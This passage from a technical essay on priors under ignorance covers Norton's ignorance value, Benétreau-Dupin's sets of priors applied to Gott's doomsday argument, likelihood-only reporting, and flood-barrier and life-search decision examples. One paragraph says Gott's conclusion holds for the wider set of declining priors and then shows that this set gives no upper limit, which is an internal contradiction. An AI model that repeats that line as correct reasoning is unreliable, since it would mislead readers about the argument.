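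Most writers blame the principle of indifference for this contradiction. Norton keeps the principle and gives up the rule that the probabilities of separate possibilities add. He assigns the same value, I (for ignorance), to every claim that the evidence leaves open, 1 to claims that are certain to be true, and 0 to contradictions.

A second argument for I, which does not rely on changing scales, is that someone completely ignorant about a claim is equally ignorant about its negation. So "h is below 1" has the same support as "h is above 1", and "h is below 2" has the same support as "h is above 2". An interval can't have less support than one inside it, so "below 2" has at least as much support as "below 1", and "above 1" has at least as much as "above 2". These conditions can all hold only if the four claims have equal support.

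Norton's main point is that a low probability can mean two different things. Benétreau-Dupin (2014) gives an example in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*. If 20,000 word counts for *The Tempest* seem equally plausible, a uniform distribution gives each a probability of 1 in 20,000. Someone might give an equally low probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a 1956 film. They would be astonished to learn that the claim was true, but not to learn the exact word count.

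Benétreau-Dupin accepts this distinction and argues that a set of priors can express it. The set favours neither a claim nor its negation if, for every member that gives the claim probability p, another gives it 1 − p. Every member still satisfies the rules of probability and can be updated on evidence. Norton objects that being ignorant means holding none of the possible beliefs, whereas a set represents a person as holding all of them at once. Benétreau-Dupin replies that the person has one state of belief, made up of what the members have in common.

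Benétreau-Dupin's *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) applies the idea to Gott's argument about how many humans will ever live. Gott's calculation is the same as in Jeffreys's tram puzzle. A person whose birth rank is r starts with a prior proportional to 1/N on the total number N, and concludes with 95% confidence that N is below 20r. Benétreau-Dupin finds it suspicious that so much follows from knowing almost nothing, and replaces the prior with a set of proper priors proportional to N^(−γ), for all γ above 1. The posterior probability that N exceeds x is then (r/x)^γ, so the 95% limit is 20^(1/γ) × r, which never exceeds 20r. The paper is therefore mistaken in stating that the limit grows without bound as γ approaches 1. Gott's conclusion that N is probably below 20r holds for every prior in the set.

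The conclusion does hold for a wider set that the paper also mentions, the set of all proper priors that decline towards zero. One such prior is almost flat up to a million times r and then drops sharply. It gives a 95% limit of about 500,000r, and priors that stay flat for longer give higher limits, so the set gives no upper limit on N. But the set blocks Gott's forecast by including priors with enormous expected totals, and a set with no cap on such priors is also at risk of inertia.

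Norton's alternative has a worse problem with learning. His rule for a special case is that two theories remain equally supported if both start at I and both logically imply the evidence. In the example of the 135th and 136th values, this gives the sensible answer that neither is favoured. But Norton admits that he has no complete logic covering both neutral and unfavourable evidence, and his account does not explain how a hundred timed events would move someone from ignorance about λ to confidence that it is close to 1. Benétreau-Dupin raises this objection, which is the strongest reason to prefer a set of priors.

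Norton also argues, again mistakenly, that probability fails on its own terms in Gott's problem because a forecast that does not depend on the unit of time must be improper. If T is the total duration of something that has already lasted for t, Gott's posterior density t/T² has the same form in every unit and is proper. The argument from changing scales does not depend on this claim.

### Reporting only the likelihood

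An analyst can instead publish the likelihood, or a Bayes factor, and let readers supply their own priors. The main attraction is that people who disagree about the prior can all accept the report. After one event at t = 1, for instance, any rate between 0.05 and 4.6 makes the event at least an eighth as probable as the best-supported rate does, whatever the prior. A similar report on life's early start would give a factor of 15 in favour of very fast rates over very slow ones.

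A report like this fully describes what the observation contributed, but it does not give the probability that life is common. Readers who want that probability have to supply a prior, and they may do so without noticing, as when someone reads Kipping's Bayes factor of 13 as odds of 13 to 1.

Likelihoods alone can't guide action either, because choosing between two options generally means judging how good each would be at each possible rate and weighting that by the rate's probability.

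### When the choice of prior changes a decision

Priors that give different probabilities may still lead to the same decision. Suppose a town starts keeping records and has its first flood ten years later. The council can build a barrier that would last ten years. Without it, any flooding in that period would cause £10 million of damage in total, however many floods there were.

The forecast formula gives a chance of 1 − (1/2)^(1+a) of at least one flood in the next ten years. That is 50% under the log-uniform prior, 65% under the Jeffreys prior for counts and 75% under the uniform prior, so the expected damage is £5 million, £6.5 million or £7.5 million. The council should build if the barrier costs less than the expected damage.

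| Cost of the barrier | Log-uniform | Jeffreys, for counts | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| £3 million | Build | Build | Build |
| £6 million | Don't build | Build | Build |
| £9 million | Don't build | Don't build | Don't build |

The prior changes the council's decision only if the barrier costs between £5 million and £7.5 million. Outside that range, the council can act without settling which prior is right. The range depends on the length of the forecast. If the barrier lasted 90 years and the damage were still £10 million in total, the chance of a flood would be between 90% and 99%, and a £6 million barrier would be worth building under all three priors.

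The council can also ask how far it would have to widen the set to reverse a decision. For the £3 million barrier, a would have to be below about −0.49. An opponent of the barrier would need a prior that subtracts about half an event compared with the log-uniform prior, and would have to explain why floods are likely to be that rare.

If the barrier costs £6 million, some of the council's priors favour building it and others favour not building it, and the set of priors does not determine which decision rule to use. Joyce requires a preference only when one option is better under every prior, so he would permit either choice. A cautious rule, known as Γ-minimax, selects the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost. It favours building, which costs £6 million for certain, because not building has an expected cost of up to £7.5 million. An optimistic rule compares the best cases instead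 and favours not building, because the expected cost could then be as low as £5 million.

If the set contains every prior, the council should pay up to £10 million for the barrier under the cautious rule, because some prior makes a flood certain. This would still be true after a century without floods. Joyce's rule would permit the council to buy the barrier or not at any cost below £10 million. Severe imprecision can likewise leave large decisions without guidance. *Should you go with your best guess?*, a forum post that defends indeterminate beliefs, raises the possibility that we are clueless about how our actions affect the long-term future.

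The choice of prior matters more for decisions that depend on how easily life starts than it does for the flood barrier. Suppose a search for life succeeds only if λ is above 1 per Gyr, which has a probability of 99.99%, 91% or 0.6% under Spiegel and Turner's three priors. If success would be worth 200 times the cost, the search breaks even at a probability of 0.5%, so it is worthwhile under all three. If success would be worth 100 times the cost, the break-even probability is 1%, and the search is not worthwhile under the inverse-uniform prior. Lowering that prior's lower bound on λ from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ per Gyr cuts the 0.6% to about 0.06%, and then even a return of 200 times the cost is not enough.
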